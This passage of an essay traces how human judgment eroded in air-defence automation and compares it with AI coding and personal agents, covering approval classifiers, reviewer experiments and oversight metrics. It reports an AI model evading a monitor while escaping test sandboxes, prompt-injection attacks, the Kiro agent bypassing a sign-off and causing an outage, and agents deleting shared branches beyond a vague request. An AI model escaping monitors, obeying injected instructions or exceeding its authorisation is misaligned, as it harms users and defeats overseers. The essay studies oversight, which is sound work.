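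Rules of engagement are a bigger gap, because most are secret. Without them, the catalogue shows what a system can do but not what its crew is allowed to do or normally does. It is therefore much better evidence that automation has grown than that human judgment has shrunk in practice. The second claim rests mainly on the five shootdowns. Some upgrades gave operators more information to judge with. Thales, which makes the Crotale, says the system's infrared camera lets a crew tell a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone, while radar shows only that something is there.

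### Drift, deviance or procurement?

Other researchers have explained how careful organisations end up doing something dangerous that nobody chose. On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The crew of the radar aircraft watching the area knew about the helicopters, but the fighter pilots did not, according to TWZ's *Tragic friendly fire incidents are nothing new in modern air warfare* (2026). The pilots twice reported that they could not identify the helicopters electronically, but nobody told them about the Black Hawks.

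In *Friendly Fire*, Scott Snook, an Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, found no single culprit for the shootdown. He attributes it partly to "practical drift", which he defines as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". People adapt the rules to their own part of the work, and the adaptations cause no trouble until the parts have to work together.

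The Army advised against using Patriot's automatic mode in 1984, but crews were using it routinely by 2003. This resembles what Snook calls practical drift, but his term requires a written rule that people had stopped following, and nobody has shown that the 1984 guidance was still in force. If units had written automatic mode into their own procedures, the crews were following the rules.

Sociologist Diane Vaughan described how a standard can slip while everyone follows the rules. She set out to study misconduct at NASA after the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that she instead found in the archives that NASA had consistently followed its own decision-making structure. Rubber seals in the booster rockets had caused problems on earlier flights. Engineers studied each problem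 and made repairs, the shuttle kept returning safely, and NASA officially accepted the risk. Each review compared the latest damage with what the previous review had accepted, so the limit on acceptable damage rose a little each time and nobody noticed how far it had moved.

The Army's handling of Patriot's classification errors fits what *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015; first published in 1996) calls the "normalization of deviance". Tests revealed the errors, reviewers called them training issues, and the system went into service anyway. The "close calls" of 1991 were like damaged seals on a shuttle that had landed safely. The comparison is imperfect because NASA's engineers could inspect the seals after a flight, while the Army had only anecdotes about its near misses.

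Practical drift and normalization of deviance leave different evidence. An investigator can find practical drift by comparing the written rules with what people did. Someone who searched only for broken rules would miss normalization of deviance, because each change was properly approved and seemed reasonable given the approval before it.

In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding looks further back, to how the armed forces buy software. In the usual "waterfall" process, officials fix the requirements first, and contractors then design and build the system. Soldiers and sailors get their main chance to comment near the end, when changes are expensive. Ding argues that this process produces awkward controls, leaves weaknesses undiscovered and makes known faults too costly to fix. According to a study of military aviation mishaps that he cites, 70 to 90 per cent of safety-related decisions are made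 at the concept stage.

Ding's research adds an earlier design dispute to the *Vincennes* case. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the main contractor for Aegis, wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. He remembers "literally screaming at my boss" about it. By Jaffe's account, the Navy reviewed the software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours, which left little opportunity to settle such questions. The display still lacked the indicator in 1988, so the crew had to compare altitude readings in their heads. Someone had therefore asked what operators would need to make a judgment, but lost the argument. Jaffe told the story long after the shootdown, which may have made the dispute seem sharper in his memory.

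Ding also examines a success. During the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, the Air Force's flight-scheduling software struggled with the demand. Its developers, who worked closely with its users, fixed it within 12 hours. This supports Ding's theory, but it is one operation, and a scheduling error is much easier to reverse than a missile launch.

Ding best explains why Patriot's operators got such a difficult job, and Vaughan best explains why the Army kept accepting errors it knew about. Snook may explain the routine use of automatic mode, if the old guidance still applied. None of them explains the 2003 standby order very well. It was less than two weeks old when White died, so practice had no time to drift. Commanders improvised it without buying anything, adding a safeguard in a hurry without checking how it would work with the mode the batteries were in.

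### Steps that people chose openly

Much of this was arguably deliberate. The Army knew that nobody could shoot down a Scud by hand, so when it funded missile defence, it accepted that the computer would handle most of each engagement.

This objection is strong for the decision to fire at missiles but weak for the decision about what is a missile. The upgrades gave both decisions to the software. The Army worked hard on how to stop Scuds, but there is no sign that anyone decided who would notice when the software misidentified an aircraft as a missile. The objection holds completely for director firing and the Aegis rules, because people made those changes knowingly.

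### Moved or lost?

Automation may move a judgment from the operator to someone better placed to make it. The philosopher Davidovic argues in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (2022) that when a captain chooses rules for Aegis, the ship acts on the captain's intent without the captain making every decision. Davidovic sees no important moral difference between picking one target and describing a class of targets, provided the information is equally good.

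Judgment has moved rather than been lost if the person who now exercises it knows they are doing so, has good enough information, and can change their mind later. Earl Chafee, the Sperry engineer, met these conditions when he assumed that bombers would fly straight. He knew it was an assumption and had good reasons for it, and Sperry later revised it. An Aegis captain who writes narrow rules for a particular sea mostly meets the conditions too.

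Patriot does much worse. Whoever wrote the worldwide criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles could not have known what would be flying over Kuwait in March 2003. The officer who ordered launchers to "ready" did not realise that this was the final decision. When the Army cut training, operators became worse at spotting the computer's mistakes and nobody else became better at it, so this judgment was lost. Judgment was also lost in the Navy's 1960 merger, after which nobody had the second group's separate view of the target.

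Davidovic also describes how human judgment can disappear while every formal step stays in place. In one hypothetical case, a computer identifies targets correctly, but testers refuse to believe it whenever something nearby looks like a school bus. The engineers remove the misleading detail from the display, and the testers start to agree with the computer. Accuracy improves, so this is arguably good engineering. But because the engineers adjusted the display until people agreed, it is hard to know what a person's approval adds.

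### Lives saved

Automatic defences can save lives, sometimes when nothing else can. Hawley accepts this for large missile attacks, and warns that operators who trust the machine too little can do harm by holding it back. Davidovic adds that if a weapon is safer without a person in the loop, keeping one there for safety is hard to defend.

Even Patriot's record in 2003 might justify its automatic mode. Its two mistaken shootdowns that year killed three people, while a single Scud killed 28 soldiers at Dhahran in 1991. Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in the 2003 war. Nobody knows whether automatic mode made the difference in stopping any that would have hit a crowded barracks, but if it did so even once, it saved more people than the shootdowns killed.

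But this argument defends only the automation. Patriot's crews could have had the speed to stop a Scud without short training, worldwide criteria or a standby order that nobody had thought through. According to a manual quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the Army has since limited automatic fire, and crews may now fire at aircraft only in manual mode, in which a person decides whether and when to shoot.

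The same manual lets crews choose between manual and automatic mode for ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, and says they typically use automatic. In 2003 automatic mode covered only ballistic missiles, so a person had to approve the launch at the Tornado, which the software had mislabeled as an anti-radiation missile. If crews follow the manual, the same error could now lead to a launch that nobody approved, unless someone stopped it or the Air Force had withheld permission. This may be a reasonable choice, since the crew's approval did not save the Tornado, and it is written down where anyone can read and dispute it.

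### The trouble with studying accidents

Anyone who learned about air defence only from published studies would think it fails far more often than it does, because people rarely write reports about days when the systems worked properly. Manufacturers had produced more than 850 Phalanx guns by 2017, but the literature does not cover most of what those guns did. Bode and Watts chose some of their 28 systems because those systems had shot down airliners, and Hawley began the main Patriot study because of two shootdowns.

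This objection is strong against any claim about how often automation leads to disaster, but weaker against the claim that judgment moved without a decision, which can be true even if nobody gets hurt. Some of the evidence also doesn't depend on accidents. Hawley looked back at reviews covering some 20 years of Patriot upgrades, most of which were not followed by a shootdown, and the reviewers had repeatedly failed to examine how the operator's job was changing. In the 2006 software test, crews shot down simulated friendly aircraft, a result that doesn't depend on how researchers choose their cases.

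Control may also have eroded unnoticed in systems where no accident prompted an investigation. Three of the four Patriot changes in the table became fully known only because investigators were trying to explain deaths. The fourth, the missile upgrades, had drawn warnings that the Army did not act on. A fairer study would pick upgrades at random, whether or not an accident followed, and check whether anyone had recorded which judgments the operator would no longer make. Nobody seems to have done this for air defence.

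### Which transitions survive

Three of the eight cases are not examples of control eroding without a decision. People openly chose director firing and the Aegis rules, and the T-6 moved a judgment to engineers who understood it and could revise it.

The Navy's 1960 merger barely counts as a case where control eroded without anyone deciding it should. The crew probably lost an independent view of the target, but no source links this to a mistake. The missile defence upgrades partly count, because the Army decided that a computer should fire at missiles but never properly considered who would catch its classification errors.

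The cuts in training and experience are the clearest case. The Army's own board of inquiry, the Defense Science Board and Hawley all found that crews were not ready to question the machine, and no one has suggested that the Army meant to take that ability away. However, nobody has published figures for the cuts, which weakens the evidence.

The routine use of automatic mode counts as control eroding without a decision, unless an order approving it turns up. The standby order also counts if Hawley and the journalist Robert Riggs are right that the launch at White's jet was automatic. But according to a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation, cited by Brookings, an operator approved the launch "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". If so, somebody did decide to fire, and the case is one of automation bias.

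The three better-supported cases all come from one weapon in one army between 1991 and 2003, and Hawley is a main source for each. They are good evidence that an organisation can lose control of a decision without meaning to, but not that control eroded steadily over a century.

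## Are AI agents going through the same shift?

An AI agent carries out a task by taking many actions, such as running code, searching the web or sending email. A person or a program has to decide whether to allow each one. In 2026 AI companies moved many of these decisions from people to software, and they published figures on how people behaved during the change, which the Army never did for Patriot.

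Most of the figures come from programmers, who adopted agents first. The best-documented product is Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

### Four ways to approve an action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A programmer told Claude Code to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, some stored only on the programmer's computer and others on a server that colleagues share. The agent listed the branches on the server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the programmer may have meant only the local ones.

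If the agent needs approval for each action, it displays the delete command and waits until the programmer says yes or no.

A standing permission approves a whole kind of action in advance. The programmer may have told Claude Code weeks ago to run any command that starts with a certain word. If the delete command matches, it runs immediately.

Under automatic approval, a second AI model decides whether to allow an action. Claude Code's version, auto mode, lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because the programmer can review and reverse the edits later. Riskier actions go to the second model, a classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might sway it. It should block this deletion because the request was vague and the action destructive. The agent then looks for a safer way. After three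 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to take over the approvals.

Sometimes a person checks only the finished work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes agents at the self-driving company Nuro that work overnight and hand over proposed code changes in the morning. Engineers can reject the changes before anyone uses them. But rejecting the changes doesn't undo other actions an agent might have taken overnight, such as deleting a shared branch.

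| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Closest match in air defence |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt before each action | The agent waits | Patriot's semi-automatic mode |
| Standing permission | Matching actions go ahead | An Aegis doctrine statement |
| Automatic approval | A second model allows or blocks the action | Patriot's automatic mode, if another computer had checked each launch |
| Check at the end | The agent keeps working and the result waits | None |

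Claude Code also has a bypass setting that removes the checks altogether. That is the nearest thing to Patriot's actual automatic mode.

A Patriot crew in semi-automatic mode had perhaps a minute to decide, while a programmer can let a prompt wait. The difficulty with the prompts is their number, which Anthropic puts at dozens or hundreds a day. If a programmer spent 30 seconds on each (an assumed figure), 200 prompts would take an hour and 40 minutes.

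### More trust and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) combined records of Claude Code sessions with a random sample of 998,481 actions by agents running on Anthropic's models. Other companies built many of these agents.

The study measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of runs rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell somewhat. The rise was gradual, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks better models were only part of the reason. Run length is a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes sooner even if its user trusts it just as much.

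People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of runs compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users are doing the supervisory job that Hawley thought Patriot crews couldn't do, and they have the advantage of knowing the work.

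But an interruption doesn't always mean that a user caught a mistake. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17 per cent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they had what they needed. The study also didn't count the mistakes that users let through.

The comparison may also reflect who keeps using the product. It covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day. Someone who distrusts an agent is unlikely to use it that much, so some of these heavy users may have trusted it from the start.

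In the wider sample, a person appeared to be involved in 73 per cent of actions. That figure is probably too high, because Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions and found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. People were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on highly complex ones, so they were less involved where mistakes are probably harder to spot.

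Fewer interventions can also mean people have less to correct. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from an average of 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

### Do people catch dangerous commands?

By August 2026, users were approving 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Careful reviewers could approve that many too. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous (an invented rate), a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presented for whole tasks. Many of those rejections were probably about taste rather than danger, but they show that people do push back when asked something they can judge.

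Anthropic got better evidence from an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research company to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it, while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

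It might seem safest to have both a classifier and a person. But the testers caught only six commands that the classifier had allowed:

- classifier alone: 937 ÷ 1,053 = 89.0 per cent
- classifier and tester together: 943 ÷ 1,053 = 89.6 per cent.

The human approval step would have added about half a percentage point, and 110 dangerous commands would have got past both.

This is much stronger evidence about approval prompts than the laboratory study Cummings cited, because the sample is larger and the task is close to the real job. Still, the testers weren't protecting their own code, and a programmer with a live customer database would probably read more carefully.

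The commands were also clearly dangerous, which made them easier for the classifier to catch. Anthropic had earlier tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user had authorised, and it missed about nine (17 per cent). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

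Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, since its business customers who use auto mode produce about 25 per cent more code changes. Its comparison of real sessions is the weakest part of the case because it covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged. Among these, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of auto mode sessions. If the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, auto mode would look safer than it is.

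Outside companies also tested auto mode. After Apollo Research shared a set of successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Trajectory Labs tried 720 times to hijack agents through instructions hidden in material the agents read, and no attempt worked against the newest Claude models in auto mode. Simon Willison, an independent developer, would "love to believe" that Anthropic has solved this problem, but he had predicted "a challenger disaster for coding agents security" for 2026. As Vaughan found at NASA, a run of safe outcomes can make a known weakness look acceptable.

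OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar arrangement called Auto-review. OpenAI says Codex normally works in a sandbox, which limits what it can reach, and a separate agent judges its requests to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI also reports that sessions using Auto-review stop for human approval about 200 times less often than those in manual mode, and that the reviewing agent approves around 99 per cent of requests. Human and machine reviewers both approve nearly everything, so the approval rate doesn't show whether a reviewer is any good.

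### Can monitors still see what agents are doing?

As people check less, more depends on the software that checks for them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests new models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make such checking possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

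One of those properties is that models usually write out their reasoning, which a monitor can read. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models were limited to problems that would take the student about six minutes. A model that can solve such problems without writing may leave a monitor little to read. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also predicts that written reasoning will become less useful for monitoring as models improve.

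Claude Code's classifier doesn't use the agent's reasoning, so this change doesn't weaken it directly. But AISI also tested a monitor that was given only the agent's actions. Researchers told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, and Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with below 15 per cent for earlier models.

The 45 per cent excludes refusals, which made up 64 per cent of all the model's runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs there (0.36 × 0.45). The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The test therefore shows what a model can do when told to escape, but gives little evidence of how often agents would try to escape in ordinary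 use. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a classifier that works well today will work equally well on the next model.

Agents increasingly work in teams, and one might hope that they would catch one another's mistakes. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of nine, made up of a manager and eight programmers that all ran on the same model. In one task they had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The agents couldn't do both. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the software had to catch at least 27. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500:

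(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient.

The agents therefore had to choose between missing patients and overspending. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the sepsis detection rate of the teams' software was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's software. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and five or less for the two least capable ones.

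Teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, so they noticed fewer of the patients it missed. When they noticed a problem, they were less likely to fix it, because each agent kept to its own part of the program. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system.

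The Army's reviews of Patriot had a similar gap, because nobody was responsible for the whole. The evidence on agents is limited to Claude models, and a second task, recommending news articles, gave a less clear result. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, so its behaviour on one task didn't predict its behaviour on the other. A person who checks only a team's finished work shouldn't assume that nine agents have already checked it.

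### Dots and the widening mission

Patriot's crews lost much of their role after the Army gave the old system a new mission. Personal agents are taking on new tasks much faster. VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer* reports that the agent, released in July 2025, asked for permission before submitting forms or sending emails, could pause when its user became inactive, and refused high-risk tasks such as financial transfers.

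Fourteen months later, OpenAI introduced Dots, which its *Introducing dots* describes as always-on agents "built to handle everything". Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, writes that a Dot keeps working while its user is away and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. However, when a Dot does background research on its own initiative, its tools are read-only. Users can write rules that block particular actions or require approval for them, and they still handle sensitive jobs such as changing a password themselves.

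In November 2026 OpenAI gave Dots a way to pay for things. Before each purchase, the user sees the items, the total and the card, and approves with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*). Each approval leaves a record of what the user allowed. OpenAI started with a limited group of American subscribers. Unlike the Army when it upgraded Patriot for missile defence, OpenAI thought about who would approve purchases before it let agents make them.

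But OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within limits on spending, categories or time periods instead of checking each one, Reuters reports in *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026).

Such a limit would work much like an Aegis doctrine statement. Suppose a user allows a Dot to spend up to $150 a week at a supermarket. One week it buys $90 of food, as intended. The next week, hidden instructions on a web page trick it into buying $100 of the supermarket's gift cards and sending the codes to a stranger. The purchase meets every condition because the limit doesn't test who benefits, just as the damaged fighter met every condition of the Aegis rule.

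The user's loss can't exceed $150 a week, though, and it will show up on a card statement. That makes a spending limit one of the safer kinds of advance permission. An equivalent limit for email is harder to write. A Dot can give a confidential document to the wrong person in a single message, and nobody can reliably take it back.

Outsiders can also slow this shift by refusing to deal with agents, a check that air defence never had. Constantin notes that Amazon stops agents from buying on its site and that United Airlines plans to block them from booking tickets.

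### How far does the comparison hold?

Agents should be easier to supervise than missiles, partly because they usually leave a record of what they did. Investigators of Nathan White's death largely lacked such a record. But an agent's record won't show whether the person who approved an action read the prompt, and Anthropic admits that it can't reliably link separate requests from other companies' agents into complete sessions.

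Many of their actions can also be undone. Only 0.8 per cent of those in Anthropic's February sample appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 in a sample of a million, and someone has to notice a mistake before undoing it. Nearly half of the sample came from software engineering, where tests often reveal errors. Anthropic points out that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort, so programmers' practices may not carry over to those fields.

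The most important difference is probably that most agents can wait for a person to decide, while crews can't keep up with a large missile attack by hand. The case for automatic approval of agents' actions therefore rests on saving time and on evidence that people approve badly. That makes it much easier to keep a human decision where a mistake would be serious. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

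Agents are harder to control in other ways. An Aegis captain who writes a bad rule endangers only the area around one ship. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026, and in October announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Everyone who uses the classifier would share its blind spots, so its errors across a thousand users would be no more independent than the reports of the same false missile from two Patriot batteries. Corrections can spread just as quickly, which is an advantage over the Army's slow delivery of software fixes in 1991.

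An agent's task is also much less bounded. A doctrine statement tests only a few facts about a track, while a coding agent given a four-word instruction can do almost anything a computer can. Auto mode has more than 20 default rules about what to block, but the classifier still has to infer what the user meant. In this respect, agents are more like Patriot against aircraft, where the hard part was judging identity and intentions, than Patriot against ballistic missiles.

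### Delegation or drift?

When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it named the judgment that software would take over, gave a date and reasons, and explained how to switch back. That is a better public record than the one for Patriot's automatic mode. But the company made the decision, and many users only received a notice. Employers can also make this choice. Garner Health, a healthcare company, set auto mode as the default for all 550 of its employees.

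Standing permissions look more like the side effects that weakened control of Patriot. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written one for shell commands, the typed instructions that operate a computer, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these permissions covered any program in a language such as Python. A programmer who adds one probably wants to stop the prompts about routine tests, but the permission also removes the check on programs that delete files or upload them to a stranger, whether or not the programmer meant it to.

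Approving prompts without reading them is drift. The testers who became less careful as their sessions went on had not changed any settings, so an auditor who checked only the settings would have seen that a person was approving every action.

Anthropic's decision came after much of this had happened, as the Pentagon's directive came after decades of automatic defences, but Anthropic's did more to repair the damage. Auto mode suspends the broadest standing permissions, so the classifier checks commands that nobody was checking before. It also covers people who used to bypass every check, which is how a quarter of interactive sessions had been starting.

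The weak point is Anthropic's standard, which was whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. This compared the new check with human review that had already deteriorated. The company's engineers acknowledged that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every command. They recommended it mainly for people who would otherwise skip the checks, but a default also applies to careful users.

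## How can growing autonomy in AI agents be tracked?

An organisation that wants to hold an agent to a higher standard than the average user clicking through prompts has to record who makes each judgment, and test how well they make it, before people get used to the agent. The US Army had no such test results for Patriot, so it had no figure to track as it cut its crews' training.

Past failures in air defence suggest a fairly simple way to avoid this. Researchers have tried several parts of the proposal, but it has no track record as a whole.

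### A register of judgments

A register is a table with one row for each judgment in a piece of work. Suppose a company has an agent that pays its suppliers (the company is invented):

| Judgment | Who makes it | On what information | Time available | Who last approved this arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the invoice match an order? | The agent | The invoice and the order records | Seconds | Finance director, March |
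| Are a supplier's new bank details genuine? | A clerk | The agent's summary of the supplier's email | About a minute | Nobody |
| Should this payment go out? | A clerk | Name, amount and the agent's recommendation | About 20 seconds | Finance director, March |
| Should the bank recall a payment? | A clerk | The daily statement | Until the money leaves the supplier's account | Nobody |

The rows marked "nobody" need attention first. Fraudsters often pose as suppliers and send new bank details, and here the clerk sees only the agent's summary of the email. If the email has fooled the agent, the summary will probably fool the clerk too. The Navy created the same weakness in 1960, when it gave the person with the firing key only the computer's view of the target.

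For Patriot in 1991, the most important row would have been "Is the computer wrong about this track?" It would have listed the operators as the ones deciding, in a few seconds and using mostly the computer's own data. The last column would have been blank, as far as the public record shows.

Whoever compiles the register should check what the software actually permits and not just copy the policy. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 incidents involving AI agents. In one, an engineer's company required two people to sign off changes to live systems, and a register copied from the policy would have listed that requirement. But Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited the engineer's elevated access, bypassed the sign-off and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

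Ordinary activity logs may not reveal who authorised an action, either. If one employee asks an agent to tidy a project folder, another asks it to answer questions in the team chat, and a confidential file turns up in the chat, the log may not show whose request permitted that. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove that the same log can fit several answers, because it records actions and their order but not the permission behind each one. They propose attaching an identifier for the permission to every action as it happens, and passing it on to any agents that the first one starts. Both researchers work for Splunk, which sells log analysis software, but the proof doesn't depend on its product. The identifier would show whose authority an agent used, but not whether that person had considered the action.

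### When to review it again

Most of the changes that weakened human judgment over Patriot were decisions about something else. A register therefore needs a list of events that oblige somebody to look at it again:

| Event | Example from air defence | Example with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| A new kind of task | Patriot starts defending against ballistic missiles | An agent that drafted emails starts sending them |
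| A new model or software version | Patriot's 2006 software demands more than operators' training provides | The supplier replaces the model behind a coding agent |
| Wider permissions | Crews may use automatic mode against anti-radiation missiles too | A standing permission covers every Python program |
| Fewer or less trained reviewers | The Army cuts training after 1991 | A company gives one clerk the work of three |
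| A changed default | Automatic mode goes from discouraged to routine | New sessions start in auto mode |
| A new safeguard | Commanders put launchers on standby in 2003 | A company adds a second approver, and each relies on the other |

The last event is easy to leave out because a safeguard sounds like an improvement. The standby order was meant to be an improvement, but within two weeks an officer triggered a launch by lifting it.

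A list like this works only if the person making the change knows about it. An Army personnel manager cutting a training course would have had no reason to consult a review of autonomous weapons. The form for cutting the course could have included a question about which judgments the trainees were supposed to make and who would make them after the cut.

Drift, such as when people start approving prompts without reading them, produces no event that can be recorded. Each approval in the register should therefore have an expiry date, and the organisation needs measurements between those dates.

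### What to measure

Five measurements cover most of what went wrong with Patriot:

- the share of actions that a person sees before they take effect
- the time a person spends on each approval
- the share of actions that people refuse
- the share of deliberately planted errors that they catch
- the time left to stop an action once somebody can see it.

Reviewers' refusals are easy to count but hard to interpret, as with Claude Code's permission prompts. When the refusal rate falls, the agent may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped reading the requests they approve.

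Planting errors in an agent's output helps to separate these explanations, because whoever plants them knows how many there are. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends doing this and giving a break, a different task or more training to reviewers who miss the errors. The software must block a planted action even if the reviewer approves it. Waiting for real accidents is a poor alternative because, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, review can fail long before anything visible goes wrong.

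The results say more when combined with how often reviewers refuse sound actions. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, uses the two rates to separate a reviewer's ability to spot errors from their readiness to object. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who oversee AI. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the formulas. H is the share of errors caught, F is the share of sound actions refused, and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve:

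ability: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold for objecting: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Suppose a company tests its reviewers in March and again in September. Here are two ways in which their detection rate could have halved:

| | Planted errors caught | Sound actions refused | Ability (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 60% | 4% | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| September, reviewers more reluctant to object | 30% | 0.6% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
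| September, reviewers less able to spot errors | 30% | 4% | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Reluctant reviewers can still tell good actions from bad but want stronger evidence before they object, perhaps because a manager complains about delays, so more training won't help them much. Reviewers who have become worse at spotting errors need training or better information. If real errors are rare, these reviewers' overall refusal rate stays close to 4 per cent, so a manager who watched only refusals would not notice the decline.

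It can also be reasonable for a reviewer to become more reluctant to object. If an agent's errors become ten times rarer and the consequences stay the same, the reviewer should demand evidence ten times as strong before objecting. But if a missed error could empty the company's bank account, the reviewer should object on much weaker evidence.

Small samples make detection rates hard to estimate. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors could plausibly have a true detection rate of about 40 to 80 per cent, so a company would have to pool results across a team or over several months.

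### Time, confidence and planted bugs

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*. They gave 36 people short programming tasks and a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a bug that passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions. One agent, for example, had to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Participants found and fixed 28 per cent of these hidden bugs in the first round. After seeing their results, they fixed 51 per cent in the second.

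Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of 71 attempts, but only 35 attempts produced evidence that would have exposed the bug. Many participants reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. A log that recorded only whether someone had tested the code would have made these participants look careful.

Asking participants how confident they were would not have helped, because they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of the cases where they missed a bug. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) similarly found that a redesigned display for checking an agent's work helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

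Time spent on each task was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the bug and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Fixing the bug probably accounts for some of the difference, so the figures don't prove that looking longer leads people to find more. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approvals stay constant, or that don't rise when the agent's work gets more complex. Either pattern could also mean that reviewers have become more skilled, so a company needs planted errors as well.

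The experiment also shows how planted errors can mislead. The share of participants who fixed a bug ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another, so a company that plants easy errors in March and hard ones in September will see the share caught fall even if people are checking just as carefully. Catching an error may also make people more alert for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden bugs that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but spacing planted errors well apart would still be sensible.

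Programming skill mattered more than experience with agents. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the hidden bugs, and beginners fixed 17 per cent. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than those who rarely did. The groups were small, but the result supports Hawley's view that supervisors need to know the job.

### From 54 per cent to 6 per cent

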